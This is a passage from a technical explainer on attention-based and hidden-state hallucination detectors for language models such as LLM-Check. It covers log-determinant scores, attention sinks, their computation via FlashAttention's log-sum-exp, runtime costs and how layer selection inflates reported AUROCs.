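| Evenly | −2.30 | −4.61 | −6.91 |
| Evenly, except for a strong preference for the first token | −5.06 | −5.51 | −7.05 |
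| In proportion to 1/(1 + distance) | −1.07 | −1.65 | −2.01 |
| In proportion to 1/(1 + distance)² | −0.44 | −0.49 | −0.50 |

In the second row, the first token's pre-softmax score is 5 higher than all the others, which makes it an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention while carrying little meaning. The sink takes so much weight from early tokens that position has little effect at first. The last two rows use a family of recency preferences from *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention*. With the steepest one, position hardly matters after the first few tokens, because distant tokens get almost no weight however many there are.

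Some models also restrict a head to a window of the last w tokens. The map is still triangular, and the term for evenly spread attention stops falling once it reaches −log w.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how far a head can depart from even attention. If the largest and smallest pre-softmax scores in a row of n tokens differ by δ, every weight in the row lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. Each term of the attention score therefore stays within δ of its value under even attention.

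They then measured δ in two of Google's open Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the heads of the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 across those of the 7-billion-parameter model, where it ranged from 0.09 to 32.7. The baseline score falls by only 4.4 between 10 and 1,000 tokens, so a typical head's δ is large enough to cancel that decline or make it much steeper. But a head with a δ of 0.09 can barely change the decline, and its self-attention weights follow position very closely regardless of the text.

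If δ stays bounded as the text grows, the decline must eventually outweigh it. Veličković and colleagues prove that this happens in transformers with a finite vocabulary, and *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* reaches a similar result for position encodings that rotate a token's vectors, as in Llama models. If all pre-softmax scores lie between −B and B, no weight at position t can exceed $e^{2B}/t$. With a B of 5, however, that limit is about 22,000/t, which exceeds 1, and so has no effect, in texts of fewer than 22,000 tokens. The proofs don't show how much length matters for an ordinary answer, so it has to be measured for each model and layer.

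Other attention measures correct for position. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) divides the entropy of each token's attention by its maximum, log i, which it reaches when attention is even. Volodichev and colleagues correct their entropy the same way but do not correct the self-attention term.

The equivalent for the attention score would be to add log i to each term, so that evenly spread attention gives zero at every position. This corrects the first row of the table but makes the last row worse, because the corrected term there would rise from 1.86 at token 10 to 6.41 at token 1,000. Estimating the usual self-attention weight for each head and position from ordinary text, and subtracting its logarithm, would probably work better.

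### What remains of the spectral description

Sriramanan and colleagues present both scores as an eigenvalue analysis. That description is correct for the attention score, but it suggests a more complex analysis than the formula performs, since the eigenvalues are just the self-attention weights.

The volume interpretation does hold. The absolute value of a determinant is the product of the singular values as well as the product of the eigenvalues' sizes, so the score is also the average log singular value of the map. It has a concrete meaning inside the model. A head's averaging pulls the tokens' vectors together. Let V hold the vectors before averaging, one row per token, so that AV holds the averages. Then

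$$\log\det\left(AVV^\top A^\top\right)=\log\det\left(VV^\top\right)+2\log\det A$$

Dividing by m shows that the hidden score formula, applied to the averaged vectors, gives the original vectors' score plus twice the head's attention score. A very negative attention score therefore means the head mixes the tokens strongly and shrinks the volume their vectors span.

This relation can't be used to predict the hidden score from the attention score, because it describes a single head before the layer combines its heads and adds the result to the running total. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, it is also limited to texts of at most 128 tokens. Each vector inside a head has only 128 numbers, so both Gram determinants are zero for longer texts.

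The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are the squared singular values of the hidden-state matrix. They belong to perpendicular directions, so each one measures the size of the hidden states along its own direction. The eigenvalues of an attention map don't have this meaning. The table compares the two versions of the three-token example.

| Last row of the map | Eigenvalues | Singular values | Determinant |
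|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.312, 0.393, 0.155 | 0.08 |
| 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.205, 0.862, 0.077 | 0.08 |

The singular values change when the third token shifts its attention from the first token to the second, while the eigenvalues stay the same. The log-determinant doesn't reflect this shift, because the product of the singular values stays the same.

An appendix to *LLM-Check* justifies ignoring the eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, by stating that "eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are orthogonal". This is true of symmetric matrices such as the Gram matrix, but false for every causal attention map with more than one token. Each row of the map sums to one, so the vector of all ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The last column is zero except for its bottom entry, so (0, …, 0, 1) is also an eigenvector, and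 its eigenvalue is the last token's self-attention weight. The two eigenvalues differ, but the inner product of the two vectors is 1, and orthogonal vectors have an inner product of 0.

In the three-token example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (0, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 1). The angles between them are about 37, 55 and 34 degrees, so no two are perpendicular. A triangular matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors only if it is diagonal, which would require every token to attend only to itself. The mistake doesn't affect the attention score, because the determinant formula doesn't use the eigenvectors. But correcting it removes the stated reason for thinking that the eigenvalues alone summarise the map.

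A Laplacian matrix built from the same attention map has eigenvalues that depend on more than the map's diagonal. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats the map as a network in which tokens pass information to later tokens. It defines the Laplacian as D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix of the average weight each token receives from itself and from later tokens. Like the map A, the Laplacian is lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each one is the average weight a token receives minus its self-attention weight.

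For the first version of the example, the Laplacian's eigenvalues are −0.30, −0.05 and 0. For the second, they are about −0.47, 0.20 and 0 (treating the zero in the last row as a tiny positive weight). The second token's eigenvalue changes sign because the third token attends to it heavily in the second version. The Laplacian still doesn't record which later token a weight came from, but it distinguishes two maps with the same attention score.

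### Where the reduction fails

The proof needs the causal mask. In encoder models such as BERT, a Google model from 2018, every token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the map has nonzero entries on both sides of the diagonal. With two tokens whose self-attention weights are a and b, the determinant is

$$ab-(1-a)(1-b)=a+b-1$$

If both self-attention weights are 0.5, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. If both are 0.3, the determinant is −0.4, which has no real logarithm. Taking the absolute value first would not give the sum of the log self-attention weights, which is −1.39 in the first case and −2.41 in the second. Uniform attention makes all the rows of an encoder's map identical, so its determinant is zero, whereas a causal map with uniform attention has a finite score.

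Some models are causal overall but let a block of tokens, such as the prompt or the pieces of an image, attend in both directions. The determinant is then the determinant of that block times the self-attention weights of the remaining tokens. Suppose the first two of three tokens attend to each other, with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), and the third token has a self-attention weight of 0.2. The block's determinant is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, so the whole determinant is 0.02, while the product of the diagonal is 0.056. The average over answer tokens is unaffected if the answer itself is causal. LM-Polygraph's code also sums the log diagonal for models that take images, which gives the log-determinant only if their image tokens follow the causal mask.

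Averaging the maps over heads causes a different problem, because the attention score in Yeats and colleagues' formula takes logarithms before combining the heads. The averaged map is still lower triangular and its rows still sum to one, so its log-determinant is still the sum of the logs of its diagonal, but this sum is not the attention score.

If one head gives a token a self-attention weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average of the logs is −1.20, while the log of the average is −0.69. The log of the average is always at least as high as the average of the logs, and the gap grows as the heads' weights differ more. A head with very little self-attention can lower the attention score considerably, and averaging the maps first hides this effect. A program that saves only the averaged map, perhaps to reduce storage, cannot compute the score from it.

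Summing or averaging the heads' log-determinants makes little difference. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a layer's sum is 32 times its average, so both rank the texts in the same order. Either way, a rise in one head can cancel a fall in another. In one comparison, Binkowski and colleagues avoid this by giving each head's log-determinant separately to a classifier, which needs labelled examples for training.

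## What can self-attention weights reveal about a false answer?

The self-attention weights used in the attention score are usually tiny. In a worked example from Llama-2-7B, Sriramanan and colleagues report mean log weights between −6.60 and −5.42 for short phrases, or typical weights of about 0.1% to 0.4%. Nearly all the attention goes to earlier tokens, and the score contains no information about which ones.

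This gap is serious because researchers have linked hallucination to where attention goes. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) treats low attention to the input as a sign that a model is relying on its training instead of the evidence in the prompt. *PAS* (2025) found that models that describe images attend more to the words they have already written when they mention an object that isn't in the picture.

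### How attention sinks lower the score

Attention goes most often to the first token of the text. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that this token received 52% of the attention in ordinary web text. No other token received more in 76% of cases, where a case is one attending token in one head. The first token acts as an attention sink, and in Llama-2 it is always the same beginning-of-text marker, regardless of the content.

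An attention head takes a weighted average of "value vectors", one for each token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than other tokens'. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token therefore adds little to the running total and is effectively switched off for the token being processed. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks help models avoid over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar.

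Suppose a sink takes a share p of a token's attention, and the token itself gets a share q of what is left. Then

$$\log a_{ii}=\log(1-p)+\log q$$

A sink with 52% of the attention lowers the log weight by 0.73, one with 90% lowers it by 2.30, and one with 99% lowers it by 4.61. Increasing the sink's share from 98% to 99% halves the attention left for the other tokens, so it lowers the log weight by 0.69, as much as an increase from 0% to 50%. In a head with a strong sink, small changes in the sink's share can easily outweigh changes in how the token divides the rest of its attention.

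Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) also note in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that sinks lower the log-determinant, and argue that several attention-based detectors implicitly depend on sinks. The size of the effect varies by head and layer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to *Surgery* (2026), the sink is strong in the first head of the last layer and weak in the first head of the first layer.

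Heads with almost no self-attention also have a disproportionate influence on an average of logarithms. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and for some token 31 of them have a self-attention weight of 0.2 while the last has a weight of one millionth. If the last head's weight grows to ten millionths, the layer's average log weight rises by 0.072, although that head's output barely changes. Doubling another head's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 probably affects the model's output far more, but it raises the average by only 0.022.

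A difference in the attention score between a true and a false text may therefore come mainly from heads that contribute almost nothing. The score can still be useful, since a head might be idle because the earlier text contains nothing relevant. But it is risky to interpret the score as a measure of how much each token relies on itself.

### The "Big Al" example

The worked example uses two versions of a short article about *The Ballad of Big Al*, a television special about a dinosaur. The prompt supplies five reference texts and asks for a blog article based only on them. The false version changes the title, the species, the geological period and one broadcaster. The table shows the mean log self-attention weights for three pairs of phrases at an intermediate layer of Llama-2-7B, averaged over heads.

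| False phrase | Mean | True phrase | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Song of Big Al (5 tokens) | −5.42 | The Ballad of Big Al (6 tokens) | −5.85 |
| The National Geographic Channel (4 tokens) | −5.83 | The Discovery Channel (4 tokens) | −6.60 |
| Tyrannosaurus specimen called "Big Al". The (13 tokens) | −5.62 | Allosaurus specimen called "Big Al". The story (12 tokens) | −5.91 |

(The four values that Sriramanan and colleagues print for "The Discovery Channel" actually average −6.65, which makes that gap slightly wider.)

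The false phrase has the higher mean in all three pairs. For the title, the gap of 0.43 means the typical self-attention weight is about 54% larger in the false version. But the phrases in each pair contain different tokens, and in two pairs they also differ in length. Self-attention varies widely between tokens even within a true phrase. In the true title, the log weight ranges from −6.72 to −4.99, a spread four times the gap between the two titles' means.

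The dinosaur pair is the most revealing because the false version has higher self-attention only in the tokens after the error. The five tokens of the false name, "Tyrannosaurus", average −5.57, slightly lower than the −5.41 average for the three tokens of the true name, "Allosaurus". The next eight tokens are the same in both versions, but they average −5.65 after the false name and −6.18 after the true one. Sriramanan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is sensitive to the error.

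Copying could also explain much of the pattern. The programme's real title begins the first reference in the prompt, so the true article repeats a phrase that the model has already processed. Many language models have attention heads that match the current phrase to an earlier occurrence, which would move attention away from the diagonal. "The Song of" probably has no earlier occurrence to match. This fits the largest difference within the titles, at the word "of", where the log weight is −5.56 after "Song" and −6.72 after "Ballad".

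If copying is the explanation, the score depends on whether the wording matches the source, and a correct paraphrase could look as suspicious as a false statement. Separating the two explanations would require comparing false statements with true ones that are worded differently from the references. The example doesn't allow this comparison because its two versions differ mainly where the false one departs from the facts.

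Sriramanan and colleagues also plot the running total of the differences over the whole article. It doesn't rise steadily, but the false version stays ahead throughout, which suggests they didn't just choose three favourable phrases. This is still only one article, though, and the copying explanation would predict the same result.

### Is high or low self-attention the warning sign?

Sriramanan et al. and Yeats et al. both associate higher self-attention with hallucination. This association would make sense if true statements draw on earlier text, such as a source or the subject's name, while false ones have less to draw on. This explanation would not apply to association-driven errors like the one about Obama's birthplace, where the model draws heavily on the subject's name and still gets the answer wrong.

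Yeats and colleagues ran templated answers through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attention score detected the largest numerical errors with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.86, depending on the subject. When the response answered a different question from the one in the prompt, the AUROC was at least 0.98. Copying may account for much of that result as well, because the correct responses quote the prompt's question word for word, while the irrelevant ones quote a different question.

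Like the hidden score, the attention score reversed direction on the repeated, contradictory responses. Its AUROC was 0.00 for both multiplication and historical dates. That is the highest AUROC from any layer, so practically every one of these hallucinations scored below the correct responses at every layer. Repetition gives the heads plenty of matching text to attend to, and it also makes the text longer, which tends to lower the score by itself.

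*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* instead treats high self-attention as a sign that a model is building on its previous inference. This is hard to reconcile with what the diagonal measures. To build on a previous inference, a token has to attend to the earlier tokens that express it, which lowers its weight on itself.

The audit also has little evidence for its view. On questions about internet standards, the attention score computed from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's attention maps had an AUROC of 0.46 ± 0.07. This result is indistinguishable from chance, so it supports neither direction.

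Attention sinks provide a better argument for treating low scores as a sign of hallucination. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) associate hallucination with a shift from attention spread over the input to attention concentrated on sinks. If this shift reduces attention to all other tokens proportionally, the self-attention weights fall too. Their detector's success doesn't confirm this, because it is a classifier trained on labelled answers and can learn a different direction of association for each sink in each head.

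*LLM-Check* found higher attention scores for hallucinated text, but some later papers report the opposite. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) write that it found lower values, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a measure of confidence. LM-Polygraph reverses the score's sign, so anyone who treats its output as a measure of uncertainty will flag the texts that *LLM-Check* would pass.

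The most direct evidence comes from *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026). Four models answered questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and 87% to 92% of its labels were correct in a manual check. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, hallucinated answers had higher average self-attention in most heads, especially in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they had lower average self-attention in most heads, although the differences were less significant.

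Yeats and colleagues found higher scores for wrong numbers in the same Llama model, so the model can't alone determine whether false answers score higher or lower. The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect this. Jalilifard and colleagues let the models write their own answers, so the true and false ones may have differed in length and style. They also averaged the weights rather than their logarithms, which gives tokens with large weights the most influence, instead of tokens with tiny ones.

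Jalilifard and colleagues interpret both patterns as a failure to share context between tokens. On their account, tokens in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B attend too much to themselves, while tokens in the other two models spread their attention too thinly over earlier tokens. This may be right, but the explanation fits a difference in either direction, so it can't be used to predict the direction in a new model. They acknowledge that their method can't separate a harmful bottleneck from an ordinary attention sink.

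Whether a higher attention score indicates a better or worse answer can change between datasets, even when the model and formula stay the same. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the score on Llama-3.1 8B using the prediction rejection ratio, which is positive if discarding the answers ranked as most doubtful improves the average quality of the rest more than discarding answers at random would. The ratio was 0.26 on news summaries from CNN and −0.30 on medical questions, so either direction would be wrong for one of the two datasets.

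False answers may also affect heads within a model differently. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared true and false answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B, and the log-determinants differed significantly in 80% of the heads. Yet the score summed over heads had an AUROC of only 0.53 on the same dataset. This could be simply because even small differences are significant with thousands of questions. But false answers could also raise self-attention in some heads and lower it in others, so that the changes offset each other in the sum. Their test was two-sided, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

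Anyone using the attention score should check labelled answers from the same model, layer and kind of task to determine whether a high or a low score indicates a false answer. Needing these labels makes the score less appealing as a method that requires no training data.

### What the other weights add

Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The model mentioned a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended fairly strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where its attention to that token dropped sharply. Most heads showed no such pattern, and averaging over all heads largely hid the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Their detector, RAUQ, therefore uses only the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token.

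They define this weight as each token's attention to the token before it, which lies just below the diagonal of the attention map. The attention score does not include it. The diagonal entries are each token's weight on itself, although Vazhentsev and colleagues describe them as weights on the previous token. When a head's attention to the preceding token falls, the self-attention weight may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on where the attention goes instead.

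The Laplacian that Binkowski and colleagues (2025) build from an attention map adds information about how much later tokens attend to each token. Each diagonal entry is the average weight a token receives minus its self-attention weight, so a token in the middle of a text that attracts a lot of attention stands out.

The first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, so after that weight is subtracted, its Laplacian entry can never be above zero, even if the token is a strong attention sink. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) keep only the largest entries from each head, which normally excludes the first token and leaves later tokens that attract attention. The 2026 detector uses the received attention without the subtraction, so it includes the first token.

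## How are the scores computed, and what do they cost?

Computing either score takes one pass of a text through an open model and a little arithmetic. The published descriptions leave some choices unspecified, and these greatly affect the scores. Suppose a 300-token text has an average log self-attention weight of −5 in a layer with 32 heads. Its attention score is −5 if averaged over the heads and −160 if summed over them. LM-Polygraph would return 1,500 because it sums over tokens and reverses the sign.

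### The attention score

1. Join the prompt and the answer into one text, in the chat format that the model expects. The markers that separate the user's message from the answer count as tokens too.
2. Run the text through the model in one teacher-forced pass and keep the attention maps of the chosen layer.
3. Read the self-attention weights of the chosen tokens from the diagonal of each head's map. *LLM-Check* uses every token of the prompt and answer.
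4. Take the logarithm of each weight and average over the tokens.
5. Average or sum the results over the heads.
6. Compare the score with a threshold set on labelled answers that went through the same steps.

The procedure involves no random sampling, so Sriramanan and colleagues get exactly the same values when they rerun it.

They also score single sentences from longer passages. Since a sentence may make no sense alone, they include the sentences before it. For passages from a set of Wikipedia-style biographies, they add an opening line that names the subject.

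### The hidden score

1. Run the same joined text through the model and keep the hidden states of the chosen layer.
2. Place the hidden states of the m chosen tokens side by side as the columns of H.
3. Convert H to 64-bit numbers and compute its singular values.
4. Add up their logarithms and multiply the sum by 2/m.
5. Compare the result with a threshold of its own.

The 64-bit conversion isn't in the *LLM-Check* description, but it is a sensible precaution because it prevents further loss of precision. It can't undo rounding inside the model, which usually runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

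Working from H is also safer than working from the Gram matrix. If the largest singular value of H is 10,000 times the smallest, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is 100 million times the smallest. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so the smallest eigenvalues could be mostly rounding error. Another good option is a QR decomposition of H, which directly gives each token's distance from the span of the earlier tokens and is usually faster than computing singular values.

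### Choices that change the result

For a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, Sriramanan and colleagues recommend a layer around 20 for the hidden score, though this score varies little between layers. The attention score varies more, and they found layers 19 to 23 close to the best. They suggest using a few labelled pairs of true and hallucinated answers to choose the layer, and show that 5 to 50 pairs roughly reproduce the pattern across layers. LM-Polygraph uses the layer halfway through the model unless the user picks another.

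Layer numbers are easy to get wrong. Hugging Face hosts the models used in the *LLM-Check* experiments, and in its Transformers library the list of hidden states starts with the token vectors that enter the first layer, while the list of attention maps starts with the map from the first layer. Index 20 is therefore the output of layer 20 in the list of hidden states, but the map from layer 21 in the list of attention maps.

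Leaving the prompt out of the attention score only removes the prompt's terms from the average, but leaving it out of the hidden score's Gram matrix also removes any comparison between the answer and the prompt. For example, suppose the prompt and answer have one token each, with hidden states of norm 1 at an angle of 30 degrees. The hidden score is −0.69 for the whole text and log 1 = 0 for the answer alone, whatever the angle to the prompt.

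To leave out the prompt's own terms but still compare the answer with the prompt, one can subtract the log-determinant of the prompt's Gram matrix from that of the whole text, then divide by the number of answer tokens. In the example this gives log 0.25, or −1.39. This version seems better suited to checking an answer against a source document, because it measures how much the answer adds to the source.

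*LLM-Check* says only to "aggregate" the attention score over heads. Yeats and colleagues write it as a mean, while Binkowski and colleagues describe the original as a sum. The values in *LLM-Check* suggest a mean. It reports average attention scores of −4.94 to −5.12 for texts from three sources, and all its models have 32 heads per layer. If these scores were sums, a token's typical attention weight on itself would be about 85%, which is implausible given the weights below 1% in the paper's worked example.

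LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore* includes the EigenScore's centring and regulariser, and replaces any eigenvalue that still isn't positive with $10^{-10}$. Reusing this code to compute the hidden score from the tokens of one text would add centring and regularisation, which aren't in the *LLM-Check* formula.

Sriramanan and colleagues have released their code. Research code often differs from the paper's description, so anyone who wants to reproduce their numbers should check the code for the token span, centring, regulariser and head aggregation.

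LM-Polygraph adds $10^{-12}$ to each self-attention weight to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and this constant can affect the score. It hardly changes the logarithm of a weight of $10^{-8}$, which is −18.4. But in the 16-bit format fp16, that weight rounds to zero, and the logarithm becomes −27.6. One such token lowers a head's average over 200 tokens by 0.046.

### When the generator is closed

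If the answer comes from a closed model, a proxy model runs the forward pass and the other steps stay the same. Sriramanan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the proxy to score summaries by GPT-4, Mistral-7B and two larger Llama-2 models.

The proxy splits the text into its own tokens, so m may differ from the number of tokens the generator produced. The proxy also needs the generator's full input. If a commercial chatbot adds hidden instructions or search results to the prompt, the proxy can't use them, and a well-supported statement may look like a hallucination.

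The best layer is also harder to choose. Sriramanan and colleagues point out that the middle layers of two models don't correspond in any simple way, especially when the generator has many more layers. Labelled answers from the generator can help, but needing them makes a training-free score less convenient.

A proxy can be much smaller than the generator. Volodichev and colleagues use open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They feed the attention statistics and other internal values to classifiers trained on labelled answers, so the strong results they report do not reflect the attention score alone. They warn that a small proxy may fail to detect evidence that a larger generator would detect.

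When the generator is open, a program could avoid the extra pass by saving the hidden states and self-attention weights during generation, but closed models always require the extra pass.

### Why sampling is so much slower

Sriramanan and colleagues timed several detectors with Llama-2-7B on one Nvidia A5000, a workstation graphics card. The times are averages per example.

| Method | What it does | Seconds |
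|---|---|---|
| Self-Prompt | Asks the model whether the answer is true | 0.17 |
| Attention score | Computes the score at all 32 layers | 0.22 |
| Hidden score | Computes the score at all 32 layers | 2.72 |
| FAVA model | Has a specially trained model annotate the errors | 9.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | Samples more answers and asks the model whether they support the first | 75.87 |
| INSIDE | Samples more answers and computes the EigenScore | 97.64 |

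The attention score is about 345 times faster than SelfCheckGPT-Prompt and 444 times faster than INSIDE. The hidden score is slower because it needs a singular value decomposition at every layer, but it is still about 28 and 36 times faster than them, respectively. The "450x" speedup in the *LLM-Check* abstract therefore applies only to the attention score.

Most of the gap comes from generating the extra answers. Computing the EigenScore takes almost no time, because it needs only the eigenvalues of a very small matrix. But a model generates one token at a time, and for each token the graphics card has to read all the model's parameters from memory. Llama-2-7B takes about 13.5 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and an A5000 can read 768 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 18 milliseconds. Twenty answers of 200 tokens, generated one after another, would take at least 70 seconds. A teacher-forced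 pass processes all the tokens together and reads the parameters only once.

The gap would be smaller if the model generated the extra answers in parallel, since they could share each read of the parameters. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge this option but note that it needs much more memory. INSIDE also adds little overhead if an application already samples several answers for another purpose.

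The 2.72 seconds for the hidden score also overstate the time it takes in regular use, when the user has already chosen a layer. That figure covers 32 layers, an average of less than 0.09 seconds each. The program can stop the forward pass at the chosen layer, which skips more than a third of the layers if that is layer 20. Longer texts take more time because the time for the decomposition grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens.

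### Recovering the diagonal without the map

Calculating the attention score from an attention map takes little compute because the score uses only the map's m diagonal entries, but storing the full map can take a lot of memory. Each head's map has m² entries, so doubling the length of a text quadruples its size. Volodichev and colleagues put the maps of one 32-head layer at about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and 64 gigabytes for 32,000. Keeping the maps from every layer of Qwen3-8B for a text of 8,400 tokens would take 152 gigabytes, more than their 94-gigabyte H100 card can hold.

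Modern software normally avoids storing the attention map. FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, works through the map in small tiles and discards each one after using it. For each token, it keeps a running maximum of the pre-softmax scores, a running sum of their exponentials and a running weighted average of the value vectors. The output matches the ordinary method's up to rounding, but there is no stored map to read the diagonal from.

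It does leave the log-sum-exp of each row, which is needed in training to recompute the weights. In October 2026, Volodichev and colleagues showed how to use this value for hallucination detection. For each token, they recompute only its pre-softmax score with itself, then subtract the stored log-sum-exp to get the log self-attention weight.

For example, a token whose pre-softmax scores are 0.92, 0.41 and 0, the last being its score with itself, has a running maximum of 0.92. Subtracting this maximum from each score and exponentiating gives 1, 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to 2.00. The log-sum-exp is 0.92 + log 2.00 = 1.61, so the log self-attention weight is 0 − 1.61 = −1.61. This is the logarithm of 0.2, the same weight that the full softmax gives.

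The lookup needs one extra score per token in each head. For a text of 32,768 tokens, a full causal map contains about 16,000 times as many scores. The lookup can run after any attention program that stores the log-sum-exp. Volodichev and colleagues apply it only to answer tokens, but the same formula would give the prompt's terms for the original *LLM-Check* score.

Extracting the statistics behind five detectors, including *LLM-Check*, from every head and layer on an H100 added 16% to the time of a Qwen3-8B pass at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. For Qwen3-0.6B, whose passes are much faster, the overhead fell from about 170% to 6%. Computing the attention score alone should add less time, because two of the other detectors need a second pass over all the answer tokens' pre-softmax scores.

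The benefit depends on the length of the text. The direct comparison with the most attention weights used a text of 7,200 tokens with a 785-token answer. Building the answer tokens' part of the maps added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes, while the new method added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes. On texts of 90 to 253 tokens, the new method increased the time of a Qwen3-8B pass from 33 to 108 milliseconds. The graphics card was busy for only 5 milliseconds more, and nearly all the rest of the increase was overhead in the surrounding Python code, which better engineering could mostly remove. For short questions and answers, storing the maps is still a reasonable choice.

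### Rounding errors in stored maps

Stored maps are also less accurate. Volodichev and colleagues checked both methods against a 64-bit calculation. In their worst test condition, the mean error in a log self-attention weight was 0.02 with stored maps and 0.0000012 with their method.

They attribute the difference to bf16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits, because the usual method rounds every weight to bf16 before using it. But this rounding changes a weight's logarithm by at most about 0.004, so it can't fully explain the larger error in the log self-attention weights, which probably also comes from rounding the pre-softmax scores.

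The improvement probably matters little for detection. On short real texts, the average log self-attention weights from the two methods differed by a mean of 0.04%. That is 0.002 for a score of −5, while the scores of the true and false phrases in the "Big Al" example differed by 0.29 to 0.77. A better reason to use the new method is that it needs less memory on long documents.

### Where the new method does not yet work

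The software of Volodichev and colleagues runs layers that restrict attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, or that cap the pre-softmax scores, but extracts no statistics from them. It also requires each head's vectors to have 64, 128 or 256 numbers.

The method also needs the complete answer, so it can't yet update the score while a model is writing. The researchers expect a version for token-by-token generation to be possible but haven't built one. For now, an application would have to read the self-attention weights in some other way to stop a doubtful answer halfway.

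## How well did the scores work in the experiments that introduced them?

In the *LLM-Check* experiments, the attention score separated true from false answers moderately well on two of the four datasets, while the hidden score was usually not far above chance. Sriramanan and colleagues ran these experiments in 2024 with small open models, mainly Llama-2-7B. The texts they tested came from models released in 2023 or earlier, all much weaker than current ones.

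### Open-ended questions without references

The main test used FAVA-Annotation, a set of model responses in which twenty students marked the errors. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) built the set by putting 200 queries to ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama-2. Two students annotated each response, and agreement on whether a sentence contained an error was 75%.

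An error in this dataset can be a wrong fact, an opinion, or a claim that no retrieved web page supports or contradicts. Sriramanan and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it contains any error, so a long, accurate response with one opinion gets the same label as one that is entirely made up. They used 167 hallucinated responses and 167 without errors.

Three 32-layer models scored the responses. Llama-2-7B had generated some of them. Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama fine-tuned on conversations, served as proxies because they hadn't generated any. The table gives the AUROCs.

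| Scoring model | Hidden score | Attention score | Window entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.584 (layer 20) | 0.723 (layer 21) | 0.569 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.582 (layer 15) | 0.717 (layer 19) | 0.552 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.571 (layer 15) | 0.682 (layer 23) | 0.569 |

Window entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token in the stretch of the answer where that uncertainty is highest, so a long passage with low uncertainty doesn't mask a short one with high uncertainty. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the model, and entropy averaged over the whole answer did slightly worse, at 0.52 to 0.54. For all three output measures, the published AUROCs, accuracies and true-positive rates for Llama-3 are identical to those for Llama-2. This is almost certainly a copying error, so Llama-3's real values are unknown.

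At a 5% false-positive rate, the attention score detected 15% of the hallucinated responses with Llama-2, 25% with Vicuna and 16% with Llama-3. The hidden score detected 10% to 12%. For Llama-2, 15% means 25 of 167, with up to eight false alarms. Scoring with layer 19 instead of layer 21 would have detected 39, although layer 19 had a slightly lower AUROC. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that detection at low false-positive rates needs to improve.

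They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. F1 scores are easy to misread because a detector that flags every answer in a balanced dataset gets 0.667. The attention score's F1 was 0.693 with Llama-2 but only 0.620 with Vicuna, even though its AUROC was nearly the same for both.

### What choosing the best of 32 layers does to the results

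Sriramanan and colleagues evaluated both scores at every layer and reported the best result for each. They chose the layers using the same answers they used for the evaluation, which makes the results look better than they would on new answers.

We can estimate the size of this effect. If a score has nothing to do with truth, its AUROC on n hallucinated and n correct answers varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

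$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}$$

For n = 167, the standard error is 0.032. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 32 independent, useless layers would have an AUROC of about 0.565 on average.

This makes the hidden score's 0.584 unimpressive. If the score carried no information about the answers and the layers were independent, at least one of the 32 layers would reach 0.584 about 12% of the time. If the layers all ranked the answers identically, choosing the best one would make no difference, and the probability would be only 0.4%. The truth is probably nearer to the second figure, because each layer makes only a small change to the hidden states of the layer before, and Sriramanan and colleagues found the score's performance extremely stable across layers. The hidden score probably does carry some information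 about these answers, but not much.

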